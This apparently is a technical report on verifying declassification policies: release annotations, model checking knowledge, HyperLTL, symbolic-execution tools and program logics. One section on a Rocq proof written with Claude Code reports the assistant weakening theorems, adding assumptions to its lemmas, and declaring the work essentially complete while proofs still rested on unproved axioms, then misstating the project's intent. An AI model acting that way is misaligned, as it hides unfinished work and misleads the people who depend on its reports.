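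| An assertion is false | failure |
| The runs reach different annotations in any other way | failure |

A run is safe if no history leads to a failure, and Naumann proves that every safe run is secure. Safety can be checked step by step, so a monitor can track it while the program runs, and a proof can establish it by induction.

The converse is false. If a program tests a secret and outputs 3 in both branches, the observer learns nothing, so the program is secure. But two runs that take different branches reach different `assert` statements, which counts as a failure. A programmer can avoid this by replacing the two outputs with a single one after the test.

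Safety, the stricter condition, sometimes gives the better answer. An example is the earlier two-branch program that reveals a secret `h` by declassifying only the constants 0 and 1, with `assume agree 0` and `assume agree 1` in place of the marks. This program is secure by Naumann's definition, because the release policy lets the observer learn which assumptions a run has reached. It fails the safety condition, because two runs that take different branches reach different assumptions.

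The survey program is secure but not safe. Suppose it receives two random bits and then a private answer. In another possible history, a third random bit arrives in place of the answer. That run reaches `assume (agree r)` where the actual run reaches the assumption about `p`, so the comparison fails. The program is meant for an environment that sends exactly two random bits before each answer, but the definition of safety covers every possible input history.

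### A proof written with an AI assistant

Naumann checked the corrected theory in the proof assistant Rocq and used the AI coding tool Claude Code to write the formal proofs. The work took about three weeks, averaging an hour a day. The result has 10,577 nonblank lines of code and 1,220 lines of comments. Naumann suspects that a third of the code would have been enough.

The assistant's most useful contribution was a counterexample to the claim that outputs never enlarge the knowledge set. Naumann responded with a proof sketch, in which the assistant found a flaw, and this exchange led to the new definition. The assistant also wrote supporting lemmas and routine proofs by itself. Work on one proof exposed another error, in the 2018 definition of a run that loops forever, but the assistant missed the simplest fix, deleting one requirement.

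Some of its other suggestions would have made the result nearly worthless. To save the claim about outputs, it proposed assuming that the program satisfies noninterference, which would exclude every program that releases anything. When it got stuck on the main theorem, it proposed a weaker one that applied only if all runs of the program were safe. It also tended to add assumptions to its own lemmas and to move the hard part of a proof into a separate lemma. It once reported that the work was essentially complete, although the proofs still depended on unproved axioms. It said the project had always meant to leave them unproved, which Naumann had not intended.

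Naumann thought of the table's row about inputs on different channels when reviewers asked for a clearer explanation; the assistant had not suggested it. Until then these cases counted as failures, which made safety very restrictive for observers who see several channels. Naumann thinks the assistant probably saved time, but that even an inexperienced student might have sparked new ideas.

Rocq checks that the theorems follow from the definitions, but it cannot check whether the definitions express what a policy's author means. The two-branch program that reveals `h` is a case where they do not.

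### Checking the annotations against a separate policy

Murray, Tiwari and colleagues (2023), in *Assume but Verify*, keep the `assume` statements but no longer treat them as the policy. The team includes Naumann. Their tool, Verdeca, checks C programs with several threads that run at the same time. In their introductory example, one thread adds up secret inputs and another publishes the average:

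```
if (count >= 6) {
  avg = sum / count;
  assume avg is public;
  print(avg);
}
```

The policy is separate from the program and refers to a record of the inputs received. Once the record contains at least six inputs, their average may become public.

To verify a program, the tool first proves that the observer learns something only where an `assume` statement permits it. Each `assume` statement is then audited. The facts known at that point in the program must imply the policy's condition, and those facts together with what the policy releases must imply the assumption. In the example, the proof must show that `count` equals the length of the record and `sum` equals its total.

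The audit fails if the programmer writes `count >= 5`, because the record may then contain only five inputs. It also fails if the program releases `sum` instead of `avg`. Six inputs totaling 60 and six totaling 62 have different sums but the same average in C, where integer division rounds 62/6 down to 10.

Murray and colleagues assume a strong observer who sees how long the program runs, which branches it takes and which memory addresses it uses. A program may therefore never branch on a secret, so the program that outputs 3 in both branches would fail here too. Because of this rule, the two runs in a comparison always follow the same path, which makes them much easier to line up. Murray and colleagues checked the underlying theorems in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, for a small language rather than for C itself.

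They verified four larger programs:

| Program | Verified lines | Unverified lines | Lines of proof per verified line | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location service | 210 | 124 | 1.9 | 3 |
| Auction server | 187 | 79 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Wordle game | 47 | 81 | 5.9 | 0.3 |
| Private learning | 315 | 114 | 2.5 | 6 |

That is 759 verified lines in just under 13 person-weeks. The auction has an optional secret reserve price, and its policy is more precise than the Paralocks label discussed earlier. After the auction closes, the policy keeps the reserve secret but releases whether any bid met it, and releases the winning bid only if one did.

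### Policies in the code or outside it

Annotations are convenient because programmers already use assertions and because a condition can refer to the program's variables. But this also means that a bug in the program can change the policy. If someone adds `r1 := 1` just before the assumption about `p` in the survey program, the coin variable `r1` is true in every run. The policy then releases every private answer, and the program still counts as secure. An audit against a separate policy can catch such a change, because that policy would refer to the coin the program received as input, not to a variable the program can overwrite.

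Balliu's formulas separate policy from code most fully, since they mention only events and agents, but somebody still has to connect the events to the program. In Verdeca, the record of events comes from annotations on functions that the tool does not verify, such as the function that reads an input. The release module for web pages is also separate from the scripts, but McCall and colleagues describe it as operational. It computes what to release without a declarative statement of what that is, and they leave such a statement to future work. Naumann doubts that releases can be defined entirely in terms of a program's ordinary behavior, and the corrected definition still refers to the steps at which a run reaches an annotation.

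A separate policy is easier to review, but it can still permit too much. The policy for averages lets a program publish the average of six inputs and then publish it again after a seventh. If the exact averages are 10 and 12, the totals are 60 and 84, so the seventh input is 24. If C has rounded both averages down, the seventh input is still known to be between 19 and 30. The location service has a budget that limits repeated releases, but the policy for averages has no such limit.

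## Checking a finite model: algorithms, cost and the comparison of runs

A model checker decides automatically, without proofs from the user, whether every run of a finite-state system satisfies a formula. A program can be checked this way if each of its variables can take only finitely many values, because it then has finitely many execution states. The operator K makes checking difficult because it ranges over all runs with the same trace, and a program with a loop can produce infinitely many traces.

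### Tracking the states that remain possible

Suppose a device holds a secret bit `h` and shows a digit at every step. If `h` is 0, the digit is always 0. If `h` is 1, the first digit is 0 and each later digit is unpredictably 0 or 1. The device has three states and starts in `a` or `b`.

| State | `h` | Digit shown | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | a |
| b | 1 | 0 | b, c |
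| c | 1 | 1 | b, c |

Ann sees the digits, remembers them all and can count steps. The model checker stores only the set of states the device could be in, given what she has seen, rather than her growing history. At every step it replaces the states in the set with their possible next states, then removes those that show a different digit from the one Ann saw.

At the start she sees a 0, so the set is {a, b}. The next states are a, b and c. If the next digit is 0, the checker removes c, leaving {a, b} again. If it is 1, only c remains.

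| Current set | After a 0 | After a 1 | K(h is 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | {a, b} | {c} | false |
| {c} | {b} | {c} | true |
| {b} | {b} | {c} | true |

Ann can have infinitely many histories, but they lead to only three sets. This method, the subset construction, works for every finite system because n states have only 2^n subsets.

The device's state alone does not determine what Ann knows. In state b she does not know `h` after the digits 0, 0, but she does after 0, 1, 0. In *Model Checking Knowledge and Linear Time*, Engelhardt, Gammie and van der Meyden therefore build a new system that pairs each old state with a set of states Ann considers possible. For the device, the reachable pairs are (a, {a, b}), (b, {a, b}), (c, {c}) and (b, {b}).

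The checker labels each pair according to whether K(h is 1) is true there, then treats the label as a basic fact. The remaining formula is about time alone, so standard model checkers can handle it. "G not K(h is 1)" fails because the device can move from (b, {a, b}) to (c, {c}). "G not K(h is 0)" is true because no pair contains the set {a}.

The labelled sets are also useful while the system runs. Bollig turns them into a knowledge monitor, an automaton that reads only what the observer sees and reports whether she knows a given fact. For the device, the monitor would raise an alarm at the first 1.

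If a formula has a K inside another K, the checker starts with the innermost one and works outwards. For K F K(h is 1), it already has labels for the inner K. It then checks, for each set, whether every run from every pair with that set eventually reaches a labelled pair. This fails for {a, b}, because a device in state a stays there forever. The pairs are enough as long as every K concerns Ann, because what she knows depends only on her set.

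Another observer, Ben, sees no digits but can count steps. To decide whether Ben knows that Ann does not know that `h` is 1, the checker has to track which pairs are possible for him.

| Steps taken | Pairs possible for Ben | Ben knows that Ann does not know that `h` is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (a, {a, b}), (b, {a, b}) | true |
| 1 | the same and (c, {c}) | false |
| 2 or more | all four | false |

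Ben's sets contain pairs, each made up of a state and a set of states. Three states allow 12 pairs, since the set in a pair must include the state, and 12 pairs have 4,096 subsets. Only a few of these subsets occur here, but in the worst case every switch from one observer's knowledge to another's adds an exponential.

### Silent steps and lost values

For an observer without a clock, each update also adds the states that the system could reach by steps she does not notice. When the silent program `x := 1` runs, an observer with a clock has the set {before} and then {after}, while one without a clock has {before, after} throughout. *The Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* (Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano, 2019) uses the same construction for both observers and changes only the update.

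Their clockless observer notices a step only when her observation changes. If she sees only the latest output, she cannot distinguish `out(0)` from `out(0); out(0)`, but the observer of Balliu and colleagues can. A modeller can remove this difference by adding a visible bit that flips at every output.

To check policies about initial secrets, the model must keep an unchanging copy of each initial value. After `h := 0`, for example, every run has the same value of `h`, so the states the observer considers possible no longer contain the original secret.

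The same problem arises for any fact about the past. *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* (Bollig, Függer and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with three runs that end in the same state. An event p occurs in two of them, and the observer sees a signal in only one of those two. Her set of possible states is the same with and without the signal, but she knows that p occurred only if she sees the signal. The checker therefore has to record, with each state, whether p occurred on the way there.

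### What the check costs

Complexity theorists measure how much time or memory checking takes as the model and the formula grow. The results for knowledge appear to conflict because they assume different operators, numbers of observers and kinds of observer memory.

| Formula | Observer's memory | Cost | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| time only, no K | not relevant | polynomial memory | not relevant |
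| K for several observers, common knowledge | present observation only | polynomial memory | with or without |
| K for one observer, future operators | perfect recall | polynomial memory | with or without |
| K for several observers, switching k − 1 times | perfect recall | tower of k − 1 exponentials (memory) | with or without |
| K for several observers, common knowledge, until | perfect recall | undecidable | with or without |
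| K for one observer, past and future operators | perfect recall | exponential memory | with |

The undecidability result dates from 1999, as does the discovery that the problem without common knowledge is decidable but non-elementary, meaning that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the complexity for all formulas. The algorithm of that time added an exponential for every K nested inside another, even if both concerned the same observer. Engelhardt and colleagues removed this increase for a single observer with a clock. Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano then extended the result to observers without a clock and determined the exact height of the tower for every number of switches between observers in nested K's. "Ben knows that Ann does not know" switches once, so such formulas need exponential memory in the worst case.

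Some special systems are exceptions. Engelhardt and colleagues prove that polynomial memory is enough for model checking with several observers who have perfect recall, even with common knowledge, if the observers communicate only by broadcasting to everyone at once. Card games such as bridge meet this condition, since every player sees every bid and every card played.

The checker needs only polynomial memory, even though there are exponentially many sets, because it searches for a violating run step by step and keeps only the current pair and a counter. In a system with 1,000 states, the current set fits into 1,000 bits, although there are 2^1,000 sets. The search may still take exponential time.

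Checking formulas about time alone also needs polynomial memory, but adding knowledge can still make checking harder as the model grows. For a fixed formula without K, the running time grows linearly with the size of the model. Engelhardt and colleagues show that for some fixed formula with K for a single observer, the problem is as hard as any that can be solved in polynomial memory. This difference matters in practice because formulas tend to be short and models large.

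The running time also depends on whether the formula contains K or L. Cohen and Lomuscio, in *Non-elementary speed up for model checking synchronous perfect recall*, study formulas about the past and present for observers with a clock. If a formula contains K but neither L nor a negated K, the running time is polynomial in the size of the system, however deeply the K's are nested. With L in place of K, their bound is exponential. The bounds differ because, in the simplest case, the checker can refute K(h is 1) by finding one other run with the same observations in which `h` is 0, but to refute L(h is 1) it must establish that no run with the same observations has `h` equal to 1, so it has to keep track of them all.

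The exponential memory in the table's last row comes from the past operators. Bollig and colleagues prove that it is unavoidable even for a formula with one observer and one K. They encode a puzzle in which tiles must fill a grid so that the colours of neighbouring edges match. The system outputs the tiles row by row and attaches two marks that the observer cannot see to arbitrary cells, so the formula "K(if the marks are on vertical neighbours, their colours match)" covers every vertical pair at once. Vertical neighbours can be exponentially far apart in the output, and the past operators identify them by comparing column numbers.

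Most of the declassification formulas in this report have one observer and no nested K or L, and they need no past operators if the model stores the initial values. They therefore belong in the row for one observer with future operators. Observers who pool what they see count as one. If a policy depends on whether a condition has ever been true, the model can record this in a flag, as it does for marked places in the code. A single formula is then enough, but each flag can double the number of states.

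These complexity bounds all apply to a model given as an explicit list of states. A program with two 32-bit variables has 2^64 possible stores, so no checker can list them. The formula ESP also grows with the number of possible secret values, because it has one part for each.

### Comparing runs directly

For deterministic programs there is a cheaper way that does not involve the observer's sets. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues introduced the logic HyperLTL in 2014, in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*. It has no K. A formula first names some runs, using "for all" and "there is", and then compares them with the usual temporal operators. Noninterference becomes:

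for all runs A and B: if A and B start with the same `l`, then G(A and B show the same output)

Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, calls this version observational determinism. To release one fact, the policy adds a condition. If the fact is the parity of `h`, the formula is:

for all runs A and B: if A and B start with the same `l` and the same parity of `h`, then G(A and B show the same output)

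The two-output program violates this, because its runs with `h = 0` and `h = 2` agree on parity but differ in the second output.

A policy about where a release may happen can use W (weak until) instead of G. For one expression e with its flag r_e, the policy requires "the outputs are the same W (r_e is set in A, and e differed at the start)", so the outputs may differ only once the condition in parentheses is true. Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and colleagues proposed an earlier logic, SecLTL, in 2012. It has a single operator that requires a secret to stay hidden from an observer until a stated condition is true.

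To check a formula that begins with only "for all" quantifiers, a tool can use self-composition, which runs two copies of the system side by side and searches for a reachable pair of states whose outputs differ. A system with 1,000 states has a million pairs of states, while the subset construction can produce up to 2^1,000 sets. Rabe (2016), in *A Temporal Logic Approach to Information-flow Control*, shows that the memory needed to check such formulas grows only with the logarithm of the system's size, and that they include many common information-flow policies.

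Pairs are enough here because a deterministic program has only one run from each initial store, so the checker can test that run instead of searching for a suitable one. This removes the L in ESP, so the checker no longer needs sets.

In HyperLTL, G moves through A and B in step, so formulas implicitly model an observer with a clock. The noninterference formula therefore rejects programs in which a secret affects only the timing of an output, although these are safe against observers without a clock. Finkbeiner lists several extensions for such observers. Stuttering HyperLTL, for example, compares the runs after deleting steps in which nothing relevant changes.

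### Where "there is" comes in

With random choices, all-pairs comparison rejects harmless programs, as it did for the one that hides a secret bit behind a random bit by outputting `(h + r) mod 2`. HyperLTL can express a weaker requirement, called generalized noninterference:

for all runs A and B there is a run C with A's secrets and with B's public inputs and outputs

Let A have `h = 0` and B have `h = 1`, both with `r = 0`, so that B outputs 1. C must have `h = 0` and output 1, so the run with `h = 0` and `r = 1` can serve as C. The other combinations work the same way, so the program complies.

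Finkbeiner reports that one switch from "for all" to "there is" raises the memory required to polynomial in the size of the system, and that every further switch adds an exponential. The basic algorithm must complement an automaton at each switch, which takes a lot of computation for much the same reason as tracking sets: it must rule out all candidates for C.

One way around this is a game in which one player builds A and B step by step while the other builds a matching C. If the second player has a winning strategy, the formula is true. The formula can also be true when no such strategy exists, because the second player may have to commit to a random choice in C before the first has produced the output in B that C must match. Prophecy variables, which give the second player B's future choices in advance, can make the method complete.

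### How the two families compare

L also means "there is a run", but the run may be a different one at every moment. In HyperLTL, a single run C must match A throughout. Suppose we change the device so that if `h` is 1, it is certain to show a 1 eventually, but nobody can predict when. After any number of zeros, Ann still considers it possible that `h` is 1, so "G L(h is 1)" is true. But the HyperLTL formula "for every run A there is a run C in which `h` is 1 and the digits are always the same as in A" is false, because A shows zeros forever if `h` is 0, while every run with `h = 1` eventually shows a 1.

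In HyperCTL*, which Clarkson and colleagues introduced together with HyperLTL, formulas can quantify over new runs at later moments, but each new run must share its past with the run chosen last. Expressing knowledge requires comparing runs whose pasts differ but looked the same to the observer. When the original device is in state b and Ann has seen only zeros, she considers it possible that the device is in state a, but no run through b ever reaches a.

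In 2015 Bozzelli, Maubert and Pinchinat proved that HyperCTL* and epistemic temporal logic can each express requirements that the other cannot. Finkbeiner gives an example that HyperLTL cannot express, which is that there must be one step at which a given fact φ is true in all runs. Epistemic temporal logic expresses this as F K φ, where K belongs to an observer like Ben, who sees only a clock. Bozzelli, Maubert and Pinchinat also added past operators to HyperCTL* to get a logic that can express everything either one can. Its formulas can choose another run and then look back to check whether the observer saw the same in both runs.

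Rabe embeds the logic of knowledge in a different extension, HyperQPTL, which adds quantification over propositions, so a formula can mark any set of moments. To express that the observer knows φ at some moment, a formula marks that moment and requires φ to hold then in every run whose outputs match those of the current run up to that point. Finkbeiner notes that model checking remains decidable for this logic.

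Expressing common knowledge requires more than quantifying over single runs. *Complexity of Model Checking Second-Order Hyperproperties on Finite Structures* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Rohde, 2026) studies a logic that also quantifies over sets of runs, which is enough for common knowledge and for observers without a clock. Its model-checking problem is undecidable in general, but decidable if the model is a tree or, more generally, has no loops except final states that repeat. The logs of finished runs stored by a monitor form a model of this kind.

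For a deterministic program and a policy about a fixed released fact, HyperLTL is the better choice, because checking pairs of runs takes little computation. It can also conveniently limit how much a program reveals. The requirement that a program reveal at most one bit becomes "for all runs A, B and C that start with the same public values, at least two always show the same output". A password check with a yes-or-no answer satisfies this, but `out(h mod 3)` does not. Temporal epistemic logic is more natural if the policy concerns what somebody may know at a particular moment, or what one observer knows about another. Its formulas also don't specify what the observer can see, so the same policy can apply to an observer with or without a clock, whereas a HyperLTL formula has to state how the runs are compared.

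### Tools

| Tool | What it checks | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| MCK | knowledge with perfect recall, with the present observation plus a clock, or with the present observation only | as of 2007, severe limits on mixing K with temporal operators under perfect recall |
| MCMAS | knowledge from the present observation, with branching time | as of 2007, no perfect recall |
| MCHyper | HyperLTL formulas, by self-composition of hardware circuits | self-composition covers only formulas without a switch between "for all" and "there is" |
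| AutoHyper (2023) | HyperLTL formulas that switch between "for all" and "there is" | works on explicit lists of states |

A checker that assumes the observer remembers only her present observation can accept a program that reveals a secret `h` in pieces, for example by outputting `k` and then `h xor k`. If the number of outputs is bounded, the modeller can solve this by storing each past output in a separate visible variable, so that the present observation contains the whole trace.

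AutoHyper avoids explicitly complementing automata by reducing the problem to language inclusion, which means checking whether one automaton accepts everything that another does. Specialised inclusion checkers can then do the computationally demanding part. The method is complete, unlike the basic version of the game. Another tool, EAHyper, compares two HyperLTL policies without analysing a program. If both policies use only "for all" quantifiers, it decides whether every system that satisfies one also satisfies the other.

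Finkbeiner's survey observes that many of the available algorithms target finite-state hardware, and that software with infinitely many states remains a challenge.

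## Checking source code: symbolic execution and program logics

A checker that lists every execution state cannot handle a program with ordinary 32-bit variables. Symbolic execution avoids listing states by running the program on letters instead of numbers, as in algebra. One symbolic run can stand for billions of ordinary runs, and a constraint solver then searches them all for a violation of the policy. This works as long as the program has a limited number of paths. Other programs can be checked with proof methods, which either produce more false alarms or require more human work.

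### Turning a policy into a query

Take this program again:

```
if h = 0 then out(1) else out(2)
```

Symbolic execution gives `h` no value. At the `if` it follows both branches and records the condition under which a real run would take each one, called the path condition. At every output it records the expression that the program outputs, rewritten in terms of the initial values. (After `x := h + 1; x := 2*x`, for example, the statement `out(x)` yields the expression 2(h + 1).) The result is a tree with one node for each output on each path. Here there are two nodes:

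| Node | Path condition | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A | h = 0 | 1 |
| B | h ≠ 0 | 2 |

The formula ESPM requires that every secret that agrees with the actual one on the released facts remain possible. A violation therefore consists of some public values and two secrets, h and h′, such that:

- every released expression has the same value for h and h′,
- the run with h reaches some node,
- the run with h′ reaches no node with the same outputs up to that point.

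The last condition is the negation of L, which has to cover every point that looks the same to the observer. Because the tree has finitely many nodes, this condition becomes a conjunction with one part per node. The only unknowns left are the public values and the two secrets. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver can search for numbers that make the formula true, or prove that there are none. If there are none, the program complies.

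In the example, the run with h′ fails to match the run with h in exactly these cases:

(h = 0 and h′ ≠ 0) or (h ≠ 0 and h′ = 0)

If the policy releases "h = 0", the query also contains the condition that h = 0 and h′ = 0 are both true or both false. This contradicts both cases, so the solver finds no solution and the program complies. If the policy releases "h ≥ 0", the extra condition is that h ≥ 0 and h′ ≥ 0 are both true or both false. The solver can then return h = 0 and h′ = 1. Both values satisfy h ≥ 0 but produce different outputs, 1 and 2, which can be confirmed by running the program twice. The solver's result covers all integers, whereas the earlier table for this program covered three values of `h`.

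The query also catches missing outputs. The program `if h then out(1) else skip` has a single node, which a run reaches only if `h` is true. When `h` is true and `h′` is false, the second run reaches no matching node, so the solver reports a violation.

### ENCoVer

*ENCOVER* (Balliu, Dam and Le Guernic, 2012), published a year after their paper on the logic, presents a tool that applies this method to Java programs. ENCoVer extends Java PathFinder, a program checker from NASA, and uses the solver Z3. It explores the program's paths by concolic testing, which combines concrete and symbolic execution. The tool runs the program on actual numbers and collects the path conditions, then a solver finds new numbers that lead down an unexplored path, until no path is left. ENCoVer builds the output tree from these runs and passes the query to Z3. Its developers proved that the tree preserves the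 truth of every formula about initial values, so the answer is exact within the tool's limits.

One of their tests is a repaired version of the counting program from the section on releasing one fact. It first moves a secret outside the range from 0 to `max` to the nearest end of the range, so it really does output 0 to `max − 1` for every secret. For `max = 2`, symbolic execution finds five paths:

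| Initial secret | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| below 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | secret | secret + 1 |
| 1 | 0 | secret |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| above 2 | 0 | 1 |

Two of the paths output expressions that contain the secret, but under their path conditions these expressions equal 0 and 1, so the solver finds no violation. A checker that only looked for secrets in output statements would raise a false alarm here.

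The main case study is a 267-line tax office program in which taxpayers can donate part of their payment to a charity. The charity may learn only the total of all donations. A tax checker may learn whether a taxpayer has paid enough and, if so, by how much she has overpaid. ENCoVer rejected the program under a policy that released only whether she had paid enough, because the checker can distinguish a taxpayer who overpaid by 10 from one who overpaid by 20. It accepted the program under a policy that released the exact amount the checker sees.

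| Test | Nodes in the tree | Verdict | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| output the sign of the secret | 3 | violation | 0.6 s |
| output `h` if it is 0, otherwise output 0 | 2 | complies | 0.5 s |
| counting program, `max = 2` | 9 | complies | 0.6 s |
| counting program, `max = 30` | 555 | complies | 143 s |
| counting program, `max = 40` | 940 | none | gave up after 43 min |
| tax checker, one taxpayer, flat rate | 3 | complies | 2.3 s |
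| tax checker, one taxpayer, rate rising with income | 45 | complies | 129 s |
| charity, two taxpayers, flat rate | 4 | complies | 6.5 s |
| one of two taxpayers, rate rising with income | 87 | none | gave up after 42 min |

In both tests without a verdict, Z3 ran out of memory while solving the query, but the time before that went into different stages. The query for the counting program compares the nodes with each other, so it grows much faster than the tree. It contains 219 elementary conditions for `max = 2` and about 1.7 million for `max = 40`, and building and solving it took almost all of the running time. For the tax program with two taxpayers, almost all the time went into exploring paths. The program computes a progressive tax in a loop over slices of income, and each taxpayer's possible paths combine with the other's. Java PathFinder visited 2,185 states for one taxpayer and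 54,601 for two. Solvers have improved since 2012, but the number of paths still grows in this way.

The size of the variables' domains matters much less, because the solver reasons about conditions such as h > 0 without listing the values that satisfy them. To test this, Balliu and colleagues also translated the trees into models for MCMAS, the model checker for knowledge. Even with each input limited to values from −50 to 50, MCMAS took 488 seconds for the counting program with `max = 30` and finished none of the tests with two taxpayers. On two small programs, its running time rose steeply as the domain grew.

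ENCoVer also requires every run to end within a fixed number of steps and the program to read all its inputs at the start. The tax office program interacts with its users, so the researchers had to write extra code to simulate the taxpayers, and the verdicts cover only the simulated scenarios. At the time, Z3 could not handle conditions that multiply unknowns together. *ENCOVER*, the tool's web page at KTH, the Stockholm university where it originated, describes the release as a prototype with known bugs that handles only integer expressions.

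### DynCoVer

One query for the whole tree is not enough when the policy changes during a run. DynCoVer, which Ahmadian and Balliu built on ENCoVer in 2022, stores the current policy at each node and generates a separate query for every node. The program fails the check if any query has a solution. At each node that follows a policy change, DynCoVer also checks whether the new policy is consistent with what the observer already knows, using a query that combines the new policy with the outputs from before the change.

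The queries for the three observers differ only in which outputs they compare. For perfect recall, the query compares all outputs, and for bounded memory, only the last m. For the forgetful observer, the tool replaces every output before the latest policy change with the constant 1. This hides the values but preserves the number of outputs, which the forgetful observer remembers.

In the film program and the refusal program from the section on withdrawn permissions, a film service shows a film, withdraws the permission, and then shows either the film again or "No subscription". The queries compare these outputs:

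| Observer | At the withdrawal | At the end of the film program | At the end of the refusal program |
|---|---|---|---|
| perfect recall | film | film, film | film, "No subscription" |
| last output | film | film | "No subscription" |
| forgetful | no check | 1, film | 1, "No subscription" |

After the withdrawal the policy releases nothing, so the solver may choose any two films. It finds a violation wherever the table contains "film", matching the earlier results from the consistency condition.

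The published query for the forgetful observer is stricter than the definition it is meant to check. A simplified version of one of Ahmadian and Balliu's examples makes the difference visible:

```
allow(x);
if x > 0 then out(1);
withdraw(x);
if x <= 0 then out(1);
out(2)
```

Every run outputs 1 and then 2, and the observer cannot see the withdrawal, so she learns nothing about `x` and the definition accepts the program. But the query compares a node only with nodes that follow the same number of policy changes. The output 1 comes after the withdrawal if `x` is −1 and before it if `x` is 5, so the query never compares these two nodes and the solver reports a violation. This error can cause a false alarm but cannot hide a leak.

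Ahmadian and Balliu tested DynCoVer on 25 small programs and a 659-line social network. Checking a scenario in the social network took between 0.4 and 0.8 seconds, with trees of 4 to 25 nodes. DynCoVer found, for example, that forwarding a private message to a third user violates the policy for every observer, while the privacy setting for phone numbers worked as intended. When a policy change is inconsistent, the tool can suggest a repaired policy that adds the expressions already leaked. A person needs to check the suggestion, because the method sometimes overestimates what the observer knows, and the repaired policy then releases more than necessary.

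Like ENCoVer, DynCoVer requires bounded runs, inputs read in advance, and few enough paths for the tool to explore. Ahmadian and Balliu recommend it for small, security-critical parts of Java programs.

### Searching programs that make random choices

Both tools assume that each secret leads to a single run, which is false for the program `r := rnd(0, 1); out((h + r) mod 2)`. A query for two runs with different outputs would have a solution even though the random bit hides `h`. The correct query is whether some values of `h`, `r` and `h′` make the outputs differ *for every* value of the other run's random bit. Formulas with "for every" are much harder for solvers.

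*Symbolic execution for refuting ∀∃ hyperproperties* (Correnson, Nießen and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for such violations. The algorithm considers runs with one output, then runs with two, and so on. For each symbolic path of the first run, it generates a formula that holds when no path of the second run matches. A solution gives a concrete run that has no match. The prototype found violations of several requirements of this kind within seconds, and the method also covers delimited release.

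The search is complete only if every run either stops or reaches its next output within a bounded number of steps. Otherwise the algorithm could never finish listing the candidates for a match. Under this condition, finding no violation proves there are none if the program stops after a fixed number of outputs, but for a server that runs forever, the search can only find bugs, not rule them out.

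Correnson and colleagues also had to change the meaning of the formulas they started from. The original definition covered only infinite runs, so a program that output its secret input a random number of times and then stopped counted as secure.

### Type systems

A type system checks a program statement by statement without exploring paths. Each variable is labeled secret or public. The classic system by Volpano, Irvine and Smith allows an assignment to a public variable only if the assigned expression contains no secret variable and no enclosing test depends on one. This rule rejects the parity program from the beginning of the report because it assigns to `l` under a test on `h`. The rules can handle loops because they apply to a loop's code once, however often it runs.

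These systems are sound, meaning that every program they accept has the property they enforce. They also reject some secure programs, such as `if h then l := l + 1 else l := l + 1` and the program that outputs `h` if `h` is 0 and otherwise outputs 0. ENCoVer accepted the second program in half a second. The type system rejects it because a secret variable appears in an output statement, and the rules do not use the fact that its value there must be 0.

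Recent systems of this kind work on LLVM code, the intermediate form that many compilers produce. *Type-Directed, Secure-by-Construction Enclave Partitioning for LLVM* (2026) presents one that enforces noninterference for programs that release nothing and gradual release for the rest. It accepts some programs that branch on secrets. For example, a program can update a secret bank balance if a log-in succeeds, skip the update if it fails, and then print "transaction complete", because the printing happens after the two branches rejoin.

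*VellSSLH* (2026) protects cryptographic code on processors that guess which branch comes next and run ahead. Its policy lists the values that the program may release and the places where it may release them. The theorem states that when two runs start from different secrets, the attacker's observations can first differ only at the same authorized release. Two secrets that lead to the same released values must therefore never lead to different observations, even after a release. The type rule forbids releases inside branches that depend on a secret, so that both runs reach the same release.

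### Violet: release as independence

Ascari and colleagues built Violet, a program logic, for proofs by hand. Proofs in a program logic consist of statements of the form {P} c {Q}, which mean that if P is true before the code c runs, then Q is true afterwards. Violet is a separation logic, a kind of program logic with a connective, written P * Q, which normally means that P and Q concern separate parts of memory. In Violet, P and Q describe a whole set of possible states, and P * Q means that they are independent, so learning about one does not narrow down the other. Noninterference then requires the secret and the output to be independent after the program has run, which is the same condition as non-deducibility.

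To permit a release, Violet divides the possible states into groups according to the released value and requires independence within each group. In the main example the program may release the last two bits of its secret `h`, which are the remainder of `h` divided by 4. Leaving out a variable that is always 0, the program is:

```
release(h mod 4);
out(h mod 2)
```

Let `h` be between 0 and 7. Over all eight secrets, the secret and the output are not independent, because the secret 0 never occurs with the output 1. Within each group they are:

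| Released value | Possible secrets | Possible outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 3, 7 | 1 |

In every row, each possible secret occurs with each possible output. The proof in Violet has the same structure. A rule lets the prover consider each released value d separately. For a fixed d, the output d mod 2 is constant and therefore independent of everything.

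If the program were to output `h div 4` instead, the first row would contain the secrets 0 and 4 and the outputs 0 and 1. The secret 0 would never occur with the output 1, so the program would violate the policy.

This requirement concerns only the final state, so a program with the two lines swapped also satisfies it, even though it outputs a bit of the secret before releasing anything. To rule this out, Ascari and colleagues record all outputs and releases in a log that the program can only extend, and require the independence to hold for every initial part of the log. In the swapped program, the first log entry is an output. Nothing has been released at that point, so all eight secrets are in the same group. The output differs between them, so the requirement fails.

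The most delicate step in a Violet proof is combining the results of separate cases. To prove that `if h then out(0) else out(0)` is secure, the prover considers `h` true and `h` false separately and finds that the output is exactly 0 in both cases. Because this fact does not depend on `h`, a rule lets the prover conclude that the output and `h` are independent. The rule accepts only facts that determine the set of possible outputs exactly. This prevents a prover from drawing the same conclusion about `if h then out(1) else out(0)` from the vaguer fact that "the output has some set of possible values", which is also true in both cases.

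The same steps prove that the program with the random bit is secure. If `h` is even, the output equals `r`, and if `h` is odd, it equals 1 − r. Both 0 and 1 are possible in both cases, so the set of possible outputs does not depend on `h`.

Violet can also handle an unlimited number of rounds. In the largest example, a client takes part in any number of auctions. In each auction, it reads a secret bid and sends it encrypted with a fresh random key. After the result, it releases the bid and then publishes the key. The proof uses an invariant, a statement that stays true from round to round, to describe the five log entries each round adds. The critical moment is just after the client sends the encrypted bid, when only the secrecy of the key protects the bid. ENCoVer could not check this program, because the number of rounds is unbounded and the keys are random.

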